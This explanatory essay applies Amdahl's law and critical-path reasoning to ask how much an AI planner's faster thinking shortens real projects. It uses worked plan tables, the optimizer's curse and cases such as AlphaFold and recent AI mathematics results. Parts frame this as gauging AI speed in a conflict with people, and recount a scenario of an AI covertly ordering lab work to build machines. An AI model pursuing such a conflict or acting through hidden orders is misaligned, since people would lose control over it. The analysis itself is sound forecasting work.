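# Can a fast-thinking planner avoid slow steps by choosing a different plan?

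## Amdahl's law and the speed of a plan

A planner that thinks 100 times faster than a person still has to wait ten days for a part that takes ten days to arrive. Cell cultures, building work and other people's decisions impose similar waits, so a large advantage in speed of thought may become a small advantage in getting things done. Computer designers have known of a similar limit, called Amdahl's law, since 1967. But the limit applies to a given plan, and during the ten-day wait the planner can do as much thinking as a person does in 1,000 days. It could use that time to look for a plan that doesn't need the part. How much this would help matters most for judging how useful speed would be to AI systems in a conflict with people, where every wait gives the other side time to act.

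### The longest chain of steps

A *plan* is a set of steps leading to a goal, with the order in which some must follow others. A *thinking step* is one whose duration shrinks in proportion as the planner thinks faster, such as designing a circuit or writing code. A *slow step* takes as long as it ever did, because matter, machines or other people set its pace. Suppose an engineer wants a tested controller for a water pump:

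| Step | Kind | Must follow | Days for a person | Days at 100 times the thinking speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Design the circuit board | thinking | – | 10 | 0.1 |
| B. Have the board made and delivered | slow | A | 10 | 10 |
| C. Write the control software | thinking | A | 8 | 0.08 |
| D. Assemble the controller | slow | B | 1 | 1 |
| E. Run it on a pump until it has proved itself | slow | C and D | 4 | 4 |
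| F. Analyse the results and settle the design | thinking | E | 5 | 0.05 |

The engineer can write the software while the board is on its way, so two chains lead from start to finish. A–B–D–E–F takes 30 days and A–C–E–F takes 27. The longer chain, called the *critical path*, sets the duration of the whole plan. The software has three days of slack, so the plan would finish no earlier if the engineer wrote it in an hour.

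The fast planner completes the same steps in 15.15 days, about twice as fast as the engineer. The plan's *waiting time*, W, is how long it would take if thinking took no time, which is the length of its longest chain of slow steps. Here W is 15 days, for delivery, assembly and the pump test. Dividing the engineer's 30 days by W gives a *fixed-plan limit* of 2, the greatest overall speed-up that faster thinking can give if the plan stays the same.

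### Amdahl's formula

Write s for the thinking speed-up (how many times faster than a human the planner does its thinking steps) and f for the share of the original duration that the slow steps take up. Count the original duration as 1. The slow part stays at f, the rest shrinks from 1 − f to (1 − f)/s, and so

overall speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s).

As s grows, the second term in the bracket dwindles towards nothing and the speed-up creeps towards 1/f, which it never exceeds.

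| Share of slow steps (f) | s = 10 | s = 100 | s = 1,000 | Limit (1/f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

Going from 10 times to 1,000 times the thinking speed raises the overall speed-up by about a tenth when slow steps take half the time, and multiplies it by ten when they take a hundredth. If a planner at s = 1,000 cut its slow share from 0.5 to 0.1, it would become five times faster overall, a gain that no increase in its thinking speed could come close to.

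The formula treats the work as a single chain, so applying it to a human's critical path can be badly misleading when the plan has side branches. If the pump software took 12 days rather than 8, the engineer's critical path would run through the software and last 31 days, only 4 of them slow. Putting f = 4/31 into the formula gives a limit of nearly 8. But the fast planner would finish the software in a few hours and then wait for the board, so it would still need 15 days. The true limit is 31/15, or about 2.1. For a plan with side branches, f has to be the waiting time W divided by the plan's original duration, rather than the slow share of the human's critical path.

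### From processors to AI

Amdahl (1967) was writing about hardware. He thought that people who proposed to build faster computers by joining many processors were overlooking the work that processors cannot share. About 40% of the instructions executed in production runs went on what he called data management housekeeping, which appeared to be sequential. He thought a machine dedicated to one purpose might halve that share, but was highly unlikely to cut it to a third. From these figures he put the upper limit on speed at five to seven times that of a single sequential processor. (The formula gives a limit of 5 for a sequential share of 20%, and 7.5 for 13%.) The paper contains no equations. In the formula now called Amdahl's law, the number of processors replaces the s used above, and the sequential share of the program replaces f.

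The first well-known challenge came from the same field, in Gustafson's *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988), which reported results from a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories. For three physics simulations with sequential shares between 0.4% and 0.8%, the formula gives maximum speed-ups of very roughly 110 to 200, but the Sandia group got 1,016 to 1,021. Gustafson's explanation was that people use a bigger machine to run a bigger problem, with a finer grid or more time steps, rather than the old one. Processors can share nearly all the added work, so the sequential part becomes a smaller fraction of the total.

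This is a real objection to one use of the law, but it helps less when someone is waiting for a result. The speed-up of 1,000 compares the big machine with a single processor working on the *enlarged* problem; it does not mean that last year's job now finishes a thousand times sooner. Similarly, a fast planner could put far more thought into the ten days before the board arrives and have a much better controller ready, but the board would arrive no sooner.

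Writers on AI have since applied the law to projects as well as programs. Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, divides the obstacles in a scientific field into deep intelligence, routine labour, experiments and data, infrastructure and capital, and verification and regulation, and asks how much of the work AI could speed up. For pure mathematics he guesses 90%, which limits the speedup to 10 times. For commercial aviation, with its prototypes, physical tests, regulators and fleets to replace, he guesses 30%, so even perfect AI would speed the field up by only about 1.4 times. These shares are illustrative, and the results depend almost entirely on them. Newman, in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, uses the same reasoning to challenge a forecast of very rapid progress in AI research. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*,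 uses a richer model in which AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. Amdahl's formula includes the first two factors but assumes the strongest possible bottlenecks, so that no amount of fast work can make up for missing slow work.

That assumption is harmless for a processor, which runs a program somebody has already written. But the planner who carries out a project can usually also change the plan. When Duraisamy applies the law to aviation, he assumes that an industry with perfect AI would go on designing and certifying aircraft by the same steps in the same proportions as now. He calls the analysis simplistic and allows that the proportions could shift once AI passes some threshold.

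### How fast AI systems work

So far, s has had no fixed value. The most quoted figure comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines a "powerful AI" that takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He bases this range, in a footnote, on AI systems of the time, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats the range, but a little later refers both to systems operating "hundreds of times faster than humans" and to ten cognitive actions for each human one. The value of s is therefore uncertain. This makes little difference for many plans, since at f = 0.5 the two ends of the range give overall speed-ups of 1.8 and 1.98, but it matters a great deal for plans with few slow steps.

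Amodei's footnote concerns raw output speed, which has increased since he wrote it. AI developers measure it in tokens per second, where a token is a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. According to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Google's November 2026 model produces about 110 tokens a second, or a 500-word page in about six seconds. Mercury 2, the fastest model in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* in July 2026, was much faster, at 939 tokens a second.

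How long a model takes to reach an answer depends on how many tokens it writes as well as how fast it writes them. Gemini 4 Neon is nearly twice as fast per token as its predecessor, Gemini 4 Carbon, but uses about 15% more tokens on each task, so its time per task fell from about 36 minutes to 21. The quickest models in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* need about a minute or less. These times are the number of tokens a model writes divided by its output speed, so they include only thinking time, not time spent waiting for a program to run.

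Comparing agents' speed with people's requires clock times on tasks that both have done, and the results vary widely. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that on tasks both human workers and AI agents had completed, the agents took 88.3% less time, making them between eight and nine times as fast. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, works mainly with self-contained software tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes agents as typically "several times faster than humans" on the tasks they complete. (METR's better-known "time horizon" measures difficulty, not speed. It is the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time.) On the everyday online tasks of *ClawBench* (2026), however, people were faster, with a median of 266 seconds against 593 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 621 for Qwen 3.5. Failed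 runs don't explain the gap, because Sonnet's successful runs took even longer.

Agents can be much slower than people, which matters when a task continues while they think. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models and 27 people on simple games and web tasks against the clock. In the games, people acted every 0.87 seconds on average and agents every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. People succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 31.7% for the best agent. Delay caused much of the agents' poor performance. Across all tasks, Claude Opus 5 succeeded at 70% when the clock stopped while it thought, but at 14% when the clock kept running. On web tasks with long, unfamiliar instructions, GPT-6 Astra did better than people, succeeding at 52.2% compared with their 7.3%.

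The value of s depends on the task. For a self-contained computer job that takes a person hours, the measurements suggest an s of roughly 3 to 10, though the most precise figure available is a year old and elapsed time includes some waiting for software. For a string of quick reactions, s is currently below 1. A range of 10 to 100 describes how fast models read and write, but it is still a forecast for how fast they complete tasks.

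The agents in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* took 88.3% less time and 96.4% fewer actions than the human workers, so each action took roughly three times longer. This comparison is imprecise, since a single action by an agent may be a whole script where a person's is a click. But METR similarly explains that agents finish sooner in large part because they often write code in one go where a person would write, run and revise. Some of the measured advantage therefore comes from doing the job in a different and shorter series of steps, which Amdahl's formula leaves out.

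### The reply and two objections

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a fast thinker can get around the limits of a fixed plan by choosing a different one. It accepts that those limits are real. If a shopping trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback, a car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to 1.2 hours, and no vehicle can cut it below one. But a fast thinker can look for a plan that replaces the slow step with thought, a quicker test, or several tests run at once; a superhuman reasoner "considers alternative pathways, and is adept at finding them". One objection is that some waits may occur in every plan available to the planner. Kevin Kelly makes this objection in his essay on "thinkism", his name for the belief that thought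 alone can solve such problems. Amodei, who lists the speed of the outside world among the limits on intelligence, allows that a major project may have an "irreducible minimum" duration, though he also expects intelligence to find ways around many such limits in time. A second objection is that human planners have had formal methods for finding the critical path since the late 1950s, and strong reasons to shorten it, but have had limited success. If good shortcuts were readily available, they should have found more of them. Amdahl made a similar point in 1967 about the obstacles to faster computers. "If it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks," he wrote, but in the next sentence he observed that designers had so far overcome every one.

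## How the limit changes when the plan can be chosen

Suppose a planner has three ways to reach the same goal. Each is a single chain of steps, so its duration is its thinking time plus its waiting time. All figures are in days.

| Plan | Thinking, for a person | Waiting | Total at s = 1 | s = 10 | s = 100 | s = 1,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 90 | 100 | 91 | 90.1 | 90.01 | 90 |
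| B | 200 | 20 | 220 | 40 | 22 | 20.2 | 20 |
| C | 5,000 | 4 | 5,004 | 504 | 54 | 9 | 4 |

A person would choose A and finish in 100 days. A planner that kept to A would gain little by thinking faster, since the fixed-plan limit is 100/90, or 1.11. But B becomes quicker than A once s passes about 2.7, and C becomes quicker than B once s passes 300. At s = 1,000, a planner free to choose would use C and finish in 9 days, about 11 times as fast as the person. As s increased further, its speedup would approach 100/4, or 25.

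These numbers are illustrative. The arithmetic works for any set of plans, but we would need evidence to know whether real goals have plans like B and C.

### The smallest waiting time

Take a plan p and list every chain of steps in it that must follow one another. For each chain, add up the durations of the slow steps and the durations of the thinking steps divided by s. The longest total is the plan's duration, T(p, s). As s grows, T(p, s) falls towards the plan's waiting time, W(p). A planner that can choose its plan needs only

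T*(s) = the minimum of T(p, s) over all the plans open to it.

Call the smallest W(p) among those plans the *minimum waiting time*. No plan can take less than its own waiting time, so T*(s) can never fall below this minimum. As the thinking steps get shorter, the duration of the plan with the smallest waiting time approaches the minimum. The planner can always choose that plan, so T*(s) approaches the minimum too. The greatest possible speed-up is therefore the person's best time, T*(1), divided by the minimum waiting time. The fixed-plan limit instead divides T*(1) by the waiting time of the person's own plan.

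Choosing a different plan therefore raises the limit but doesn't always remove it. In the example, the limit rises by a factor of 90/4, or 22.5, the ratio of the wait in the person's plan to the shortest wait available. If every plan for the goal included the same 60-day wait, no choice of plan could raise the speed-up above 100/60, or 1.67. If some plan needed no waiting, this limit would disappear, but the overall speed-up still couldn't exceed s, which would require every step, including the slow ones, to shrink by a factor of s. This assumes that the person and the planner know the same plans. A planner that found a plan faster than the person's even at human speed could exceed s, and AI agents that finish a job in far fewer actions than people may partly be doing this.

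Plan C needs 4,990 more days of thinking than plan A, or nearly 14 years, and saves 86 days of waiting. That is 58 more days of thinking for each day of waiting saved, which a slow thinker would never accept. A large team could finish the thinking sooner if the work divided neatly among its members. But even if it divided perfectly, C would need 300 people just to match B, and most hard thinking divides much less well than that.

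This affects estimates of the slow share f from past projects. Duraisamy's 30% for commercial aviation, for example, describes methods that suited people who think at human speed. Nobody would have scheduled a plan like C, or even worked it out, so its absence from the record is weak evidence that no such plan exists. The absence of a plan like B is stronger evidence, because B becomes worthwhile at under three times human thinking speed, and a well-staffed team in a hurry would have had good reason to find it.

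Being able to choose the plan also changes how the overall speed-up grows with s. With a fixed plan, Amdahl's formula implies that each doubling of s multiplies the overall speed-up by less than the previous doubling did. In the example, the speed-up rises from 4.5 at s = 100 to only 4.8 at s = 300 and seems to level off below 5, but it reaches 11 at s = 1,000 because the planner has switched to C. Someone who stopped measuring at s = 300 would badly underestimate the final limit. At the speeds people have measured on self-contained computer jobs, roughly 3 to 10, and even at the top of Amodei's range of 10 to 100, B would be the best plan and C would not help.

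Economists describe production in a similar way. Each method may need its inputs in fixed proportions, but an industry that can switch methods can still use more of one input and less of another.

### The precedent in computing

Computer scientists had a version of this argument in 1988, when Gustafson replied to Amdahl that people with a bigger machine run a bigger problem. They let it grow until it fills the time they are willing to wait, so he held the running time constant instead of the problem. If N is the number of processors and g is the sequential share of the time *on the parallel machine*, then

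scaled speed-up = N − (N − 1)g.

With 1,024 processors and g = 0.4%, this gives 1,020, where Amdahl's formula with f = 0.4% gives about 200.

The two formulas don't really conflict, because Gustafson changed the job and left Amdahl's law intact. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* (Shi, 1996) argues that they are identical and that the dispute came from misunderstanding both. Suppose a job takes 1,000 seconds on 1,024 processors, and 4 of those seconds are sequential. A single processor would need 4 + 996 × 1,024 seconds, or about 1.02 million, so the speed-up is about 1,020. The 4 sequential seconds are only about four millionths of the single processor's time, and Amdahl's formula with f set to that fraction also gives about 1,020.

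Growing the job also has diminishing returns. *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988), a NASA report, warns against confusing more work with a larger problem, because the work in many scientific methods grows faster than the size of the problem. If it grows with the cube of the size, a thousand times as much work handles a problem only ten times as large. HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015) points out that some users have problems that stay the same size. A planner with a fixed goal is in the same position.

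For these users, the closer precedent is replacing a serial algorithm with a parallel one. Suppose a shop owner has the daily takings for 1,024 days and wants the running total after each day. The obvious method adds one day at a time. This takes 1,023 additions, and each has to wait for the one before, so extra processors don't make it any faster.

Another method works in rounds. In the first round, the computer adds to each number the one just before it. The distance then doubles each round, to two places back, then four, then eight, and after ten rounds every position holds its running total. This takes 9,217 additions where the obvious method takes 1,023, so with one processor it is nine times slower. But the additions within a round don't depend on one another, so several processors can do them at the same time. With ten processors this method is faster than the obvious one, and with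 1,023 it takes ten rounds instead of 1,023 steps.

So the longer calculation is faster for a machine that can do many additions at once, much as C is the faster plan for a fast-thinking planner. AI developers made a similar change when they replaced recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time, with transformers, which can process all the words of a training text at once. But some calculations seem to have no parallel version, and computer scientists call these inherently sequential.

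### When experts misjudge the minimum

People often assume that the best method found so far is the best possible one. In autumn 2026, AI systems corrected two widely held beliefs about a minimum, one too high and the other too low.

The discrete Fourier transform converts a series of n measurements, such as a short recording of sound, into the strengths of the frequencies in it. Calculating each frequency separately takes about n² operations. The fast Fourier transform (FFT), which Cooley and Tukey published in 1965, takes about n log n. For a million measurements, that is roughly 20 million operations instead of a trillion. *Faster Fourier Transform* (Cook, 2026) reports that nobody improved on n log n by more than a constant factor for six decades, and that it seemed to be the best possible.

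On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large batch of results from an unreleased model, described in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. One was a Fourier transform that takes about n(log n)^(1−ε) operations, where Cook gives ε as 10^−13. For a million measurements, this saves about three operations in every ten trillion, even if the method has no other overhead. Yet the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) observed in *The Mathocalypse* that it broke a barrier that had stood since the 1960s. Cook wrote the next day that the improvement might grow.

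On 24 November, after seven weeks, OpenAI proved that the exponent of the logarithm can fall from 1 to a half, and no further. The proof, described in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026), concerns linear circuits, the standard model for this kind of calculation. Each gate multiplies two earlier values by fixed weights and adds the results, and a circuit's size is the number of gates it has. Every such circuit for the Fourier transform needs at least a constant times n√(log n) gates, and there are circuits that come as close to this growth rate as one likes. Lean, a program that checks proofs, has verified both halves of the result.

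Earlier proofs that n log n was necessary all restricted the circuits. Jacques Morgenstern's 1973 proof assumed that no weight in the circuit is larger than one in absolute value. His theorem still holds, so any circuit that beats n log n has to use larger weights. A minimum holds only for the methods its proof covers, and the same caution applies to any claim that a project can't take less than a certain time.

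Many experts had guessed too low a limit for matrix multiplication. The number of operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as n to some power, called ω. The schoolbook method has a power of 3, and in the late 1960s Volker Strassen found a method with a power of about 2.81. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that colleagues often told him they were extremely confident that ω was 2. He reports that OpenAI proved in October that a power of 9/4 is achievable, and on 24 November that no lower power is.

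All these results count operations, not waiting time. OpenAI reduced the total work for the Fourier transform but not the minimum wait. *What AI math is like* (2026) notes that the longest chain in an FFT has about log n steps. For a million measurements, that is 20 steps. No circuit of two-input gates can have a shorter chain, because each output depends on all million inputs and combining them two at a time takes 20 rounds. With enough processors, the 1965 method therefore already had the shortest possible wait.

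Little will change in practice either, at least for now. Maier points out that the circuit model doesn't count the time spent moving data, which takes up much of the running time of real FFT programs. For a million samples, the new method could save at most a factor of four or five, before accounting for its constant factors. According to *What AI math is like*, most, but not all, recent AI-discovered algorithms have constants so large that the algorithms don't matter at any practical size.

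The difference between a limit on known methods and a limit on all methods still applies to projects. Search can lower the first limit by finding a better method. Showing that no method can do better takes a proof, which was possible for circuits because the circuit model defines exactly what counts as a method. Nobody has such a definition for the ways to build a factory or test a drug. A planner working on goals like these can find a plan with less waiting than people thought possible, but it will rarely be able to prove that no other plan has even less.

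The same release also includes a case where s may have been very large. One of its papers gives a way to multiply whole numbers in fewer than n log n steps. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026), a co-author of the previous record method, describes trying to understand that paper. After two weeks of very hard work, Harvey had understood only a small fraction of it, even with an AI model, Claude Fable 5.1, to explain it. Fable seemed to read and understand the whole paper in a few minutes. Two working weeks are about 80 hours, so for this task s may have been around 1,000 or more, well past the point where C becomes the best plan in the example. But the task was to understand a finished argument, and devising a new plan may not speed up nearly as much.

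### The cost of looking

The formula for T*(s) assumes that the planner already knows its plans. Usually it has to find them, but this is a thinking step, so a fast planner does it quickly. It can often do this during a wait, such as the ten-day delivery in the pump example, without delaying anything.

Searching through more plans has diminishing returns. Suppose the available plans consist entirely of waiting, and their durations follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 100 days and a standard deviation of 10 days.

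| Plans examined | Shortest plan, in standard deviations below the mean | Its expected duration, in days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 85 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 68 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 61 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 51 |

The first 100 plans save 25 days. The next 9,900 save only about half as much again.

Searching for a plan also takes time. If a person needs a day to think up and assess each plan, they do best to stop after five or six, and they finish in about 93 days, including the search. A planner that thinks 1,000 times faster (s = 1,000) should look at about 2,600 plans and will finish in 67 or 68 days. That is only about 1.4 times faster than the person, which is hardly better than its result with plan A.

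Assuming that plans are drawn at random is probably too pessimistic about a capable planner, which could find the longest wait in its best plan so far and look for ways around that step. It could also drop a bad plan long before working it out in full. But the bell curve is too optimistic about the fastest plans, because it has no lower limit, while real plans can't take less than the minimum waiting time.

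The calculation also explains why A, B and C are so far apart. If ordinary plans for that goal needed an average of about 90 days of waiting, with a standard deviation of 10, then C, at 4 days, would be more than eight standard deviations below the average. Random search would need far more than a million billion tries to find it. C has to be a different kind of plan, just as the method of rounds is a different kind of addition. A fast planner's gain therefore depends more on whether it can think of new kinds of plan than on how many plans it can examine.

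### Plans that look faster than they are

A planner has to estimate how long each plan will take, and choosing the plan with the best estimate introduces another error. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and analysed it for business decisions. Even if each estimate is right on average, the option that looks best tends to be one the analyst has overrated, so the result is usually worse than expected.

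Because of the optimizer's curse, the plan that looks fastest tends to be one whose duration the planner has underestimated. Suppose three plans all take exactly 100 days, and the planner's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 days. The lowest of the three estimates will average 91.5 days, so a planner that picks the plan with that estimate will wait 8.5 days longer than it expected, on average. With 30 plans the gap grows to about 20 days, since *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts the disappointment for 30 options at around two standard deviations. With 10,000 plans it is nearly 39 days. The table in the last section would look the same in this case, with a "61-day" plan at the end of a long search, even though no plan would save any time.

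In practice, some of the variation in the plans' estimated durations is real and some is error. If the true durations have a standard deviation of 10 days and the estimation errors have the same standard deviation, then on average half of any apparent saving is real.

| Plans examined | Best plan seems to take | It actually takes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65 days | 82 days |
| 10,000 | 46 days | 73 days |

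Searching more still helps, but the errors in the planner's expectations grow faster than its results improve, even if the planner has no bias. People also tend to underestimate how long their own plans will take, which is known as the planning fallacy.

The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options' true values differ more. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives new figures for a three-option example, because an error in the original simulation had understated the problem. When the options are equally good, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54 (the original paper had 0.22), and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, it is 0.07, and the choice is right 98% of the time. At s = 1,000, a planner that misjudged durations by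 ten days or so would be very unlikely to choose A, which takes 90 days, over B or C. It could easily rank B and C in the wrong order, since they are only 11 days apart.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the planner already knew about plans of that sort, which pulls extreme estimates towards the average. If every estimate is equally uncertain and the planner knew the same about each plan, this corrects its expectations without changing its choice. The choice can change when some estimates are much less certain than others. Suppose plans for a goal typically take 100 days, with a standard deviation of 10. A familiar plan is estimated at 70 days, with an error of about 2, and an untried plan at 60 days, with an error of about 20. After the correction, the familiar plan's expected duration is 71 days and the untried plan's is 92.

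This correction is largest for plans like C, which nobody has carried out. More thought can reduce errors that come from careless reasoning, and a fast thinker has an advantage here because it can recheck its best candidates many times. But if the error comes from not knowing how a material or a supplier will behave, the planner may need to run a trial, which is a slow step. The trial then takes up part of the time the new plan saved.

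### Plans that are fast when they work

A plan can also fail. If a plan takes t days and succeeds with probability q, and the planner starts again after each failure, the plan takes 1/q attempts on average, so its expected duration is t/q days. At s = 1,000, a version of C that works 10% of the time has an expected duration of 9/0.1, or 90 days, and no longer has any advantage over A. If B works 90% of the time, its expected duration is 20.2/0.9, or 22.4 days, and C would have to succeed at least 40% of the time to be worth choosing over B.

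If anything, averages make the unreliable plan look better than it is. After ten attempts at C over 90 days, the planner would still have a 35% chance of not having succeeded. To be 95% sure of success, it would have to allow for 29 attempts at C, or 261 days, compared with two attempts at B, or 40 days.

Even faster thinking doesn't make C better than B. As s grows without limit, C's expected duration approaches 4/0.1, or 40 days, while B's approaches 20/0.9, or about 22. When plans can fail and the planner can retry them, the limit therefore depends on the smallest value of waiting time divided by the chance of success. If A always works, accounting for failures in the other plans lowers the greatest speed-up in the example from 25 to 4.5.

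The assumptions behind the formula t/q can fail, making its estimate too high or too low. If the planner can reuse its design and needs to repeat only the slow steps, the version of C that works 10% of the time takes 5 + 4/0.1, or 45 days, and C becomes worth choosing once it works about 23% of the time. Noticing failures early or learning from them reduces the time further. But if the plan fails because of a mistaken belief about the world, every retry will fail for the same reason, and some goals allow only one attempt.

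OpenAI's release in October is a real case of quick attempts with a low rate of success. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, the company put about 4,000 open problems to its model and released results on 372 of them, or 9%. About 63% of those were full solutions. Each result took three hours of computing on average. If the failed attempts took as long, the company spent about 32 hours of computing for each result, which is trivial for a problem that mathematicians had left open for years. (This doesn't mean that another run would solve 9% of the remainder, since the unsolved problems are probably the harder ones.)

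A low success rate did little harm there, because a failed proof uses only computing time and the company could run its attempts in parallel. A program can also check a finished proof without waiting for anything in the outside world. But when C fails, the planner has lost four days to waiting, and more thinking can't recover them.

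## Replacing a slow step with thought or a faster process

A plan like C exists only if something can replace most of the waiting in A. Experiments are among the hardest steps to replace, because people run them to learn what nobody knows yet. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, based his 2008 argument against very rapid AI progress on this difficulty.

### Kelly's argument and the reply

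*Thinkism*, a post on Kelly's blog The Technium, responds to a scenario in which an AI smarter than any person appears on the internet. Within hours it works out how to design proteins that fold as it wants. It emails orders to online laboratories, and two days later a courier brings the parts of a tiny machine that can build more advanced machines. Kelly thinks "not much" would happen the next day. No mind could work out how cells age by reading everything scientists have published, because the necessary data don't exist yet and have to come from experiments. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, since nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. A computer can simulate a cell faster than the cell lives, but researchers then have to test the simulation against real cells, at the cells' pace.

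Kelly accepts that such an AI would speed up science, and hopes it would do so significantly. But he claims that for goals like ending ageing, every plan includes a lot of waiting.

In reply, *If Anyone Builds It* lists ways that thinking can reduce the time spent on experiments. A fast thinker may notice that old observations already answer its question. It may find a quicker test that is just as reliable, get several answers from one complicated test, or build equipment that runs tests faster. It can also run many rough tests in parallel, or build a device that works whichever of its best guesses is true. Each works in some cases but depends on conditions that the list mostly omits.

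### Answers already in the data

A planner can reuse old data without waiting. It lists the explanations it can think of, works out what each one predicts for observations people have already made, and drops those whose predictions are wrong.

The main example in *If Anyone Builds It* is Einstein's general theory of relativity. Astronomers confirmed one of its predictions in May 1919, when they photographed stars near the sun during an eclipse and found that the sun's gravity had bent their light. According to the reply, this eight-year wait held up no real progress, because careful thinkers could already tell that the theory was right. The theory explained a slow shift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong.

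The Mercury part of this is sound. Astronomers had known about the shift in Mercury's orbit since 1859, and the unexplained part is about 43 arcseconds per century. In 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated that an early version of the theory gave only 18. The final version, in November 1915, gave 43 without any adjustable numbers. Data more than fifty years old therefore counted against the early version and strongly supported the final one.

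But the eight-year figure is a problem for the example, because the eclipse that tested the final theory came only three and a half years after it. The wait was eight years only if we count from 1911, when Einstein first published a figure for how much the sun bends starlight, and that figure was about half the correct one. A German expedition set out to measure the bending at an eclipse in 1914, but war broke out and Russia interned its members. If they had succeeded, they would have found that Einstein's prediction was wrong. More thought did correct the theory before any new measurement arrived, but anyone who trusted the theory in 1912 would have relied on a wrong number.

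The same data had also led a very good astronomer to a wrong conclusion. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier correctly predicted a new planet, Neptune, from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In 1859 he explained Mercury's shift in the same way, with an unseen planet closer to the sun. Astronomers searched for that planet for decades, but it doesn't exist. Le Verrier's reasoning was sensible, but the right theory wasn't among the explanations he could consider, and he couldn't have discovered that from the Mercury data alone.

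*If Anyone Builds It* adds that faster tests of relativity were possible, such as comparing clocks on satellites, which takes less than a day. A clock on a GPS satellite gains about 38 microseconds a day on a clock on the ground, and atomic clocks can easily measure that. But in 1915 nobody had an atomic clock or a satellite. A fast test helps a planner that already has the equipment or can get it before the slow test would finish.

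*Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down*, a short answer to the same question the book addresses, argues more generally that becoming confident in a theory often takes little more information than thinking of it. One bit can decide between two equally likely options, so picking one theory out of a million takes about 20 bits. Another 10 bits in its favour raise its odds to about 1,000 to 1. Existing data will often contain those 10 bits, but this calculation assumes that the true theory is among the million.

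*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, gives an example with the same condition. About half the people in one study recognised Napoleon in a picture of 6 by 7 pixels, which holds only about 168 bits. They could do this because they already knew his face, and choosing one face from a thousand familiar ones takes only 10 bits. Nobody could have learned what Napoleon looked like from that picture.

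Protein structure prediction is the best-known case of a computer replacing a laboratory step. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 could predict many shapes accurately from the chain alone, and by 2022 the company had released predictions for about 200 million proteins. Two of AlphaFold 2's creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, won a Nobel Prize for it (Griffin, Wallace and colleagues, 2024, *A new golden age of discovery*). Kelly's 2008 scenario included a computer solving a problem of this kind, and the people he was criticising were broadly right on that point.

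AlphaFold still needed experiments, but laboratories had already done them. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures that those laboratories had deposited in a public archive since 1971. *AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus* (2024) notes that AlphaFold predicts new structures from known ones and so avoids the cost of conventional methods. No comparable archive exists for most of what biologists want to know, such as how a drug will affect a person over ten years.

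Scientists now routinely use tools of this kind. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) found that the scientists they surveyed use specialised AI models about as much as AI coding assistants. But a protein's shape doesn't establish what it does in a cell. Mihai Codreanu, an economist at Google, explains in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that researchers have to make the protein and test it in a living system to check a predicted function.

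An AI discovery from September 2026 stopped at the same point. Anthropic announced that about 950 copies of its model Claude, searching DNA databases for 21 hours, had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. The copies did nearly 20,000 hours of searching in total, all of it through sequences that other people had collected. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), nobody knew in early October what the system does. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a former doctoral researcher in Copenhagen, told CNN that the finding was essentially the same as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Anthropic says it doesn't train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't see them. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, but thought people had probably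 guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. If they did, the 21 hours don't include all the thinking behind the discovery.

### Simulating the test

When old data don't contain the answer, a planner may be able to calculate it with a simulation, which starts from a system's current state and repeatedly applies rules for how the system changes. An engineer can simulate a century of storms on a bridge in an afternoon. This requires accurate rules, good measurements of the starting state and enough computing power. Engineers have all three for the bridge, but biologists lack many of the rules for a whole human cell.

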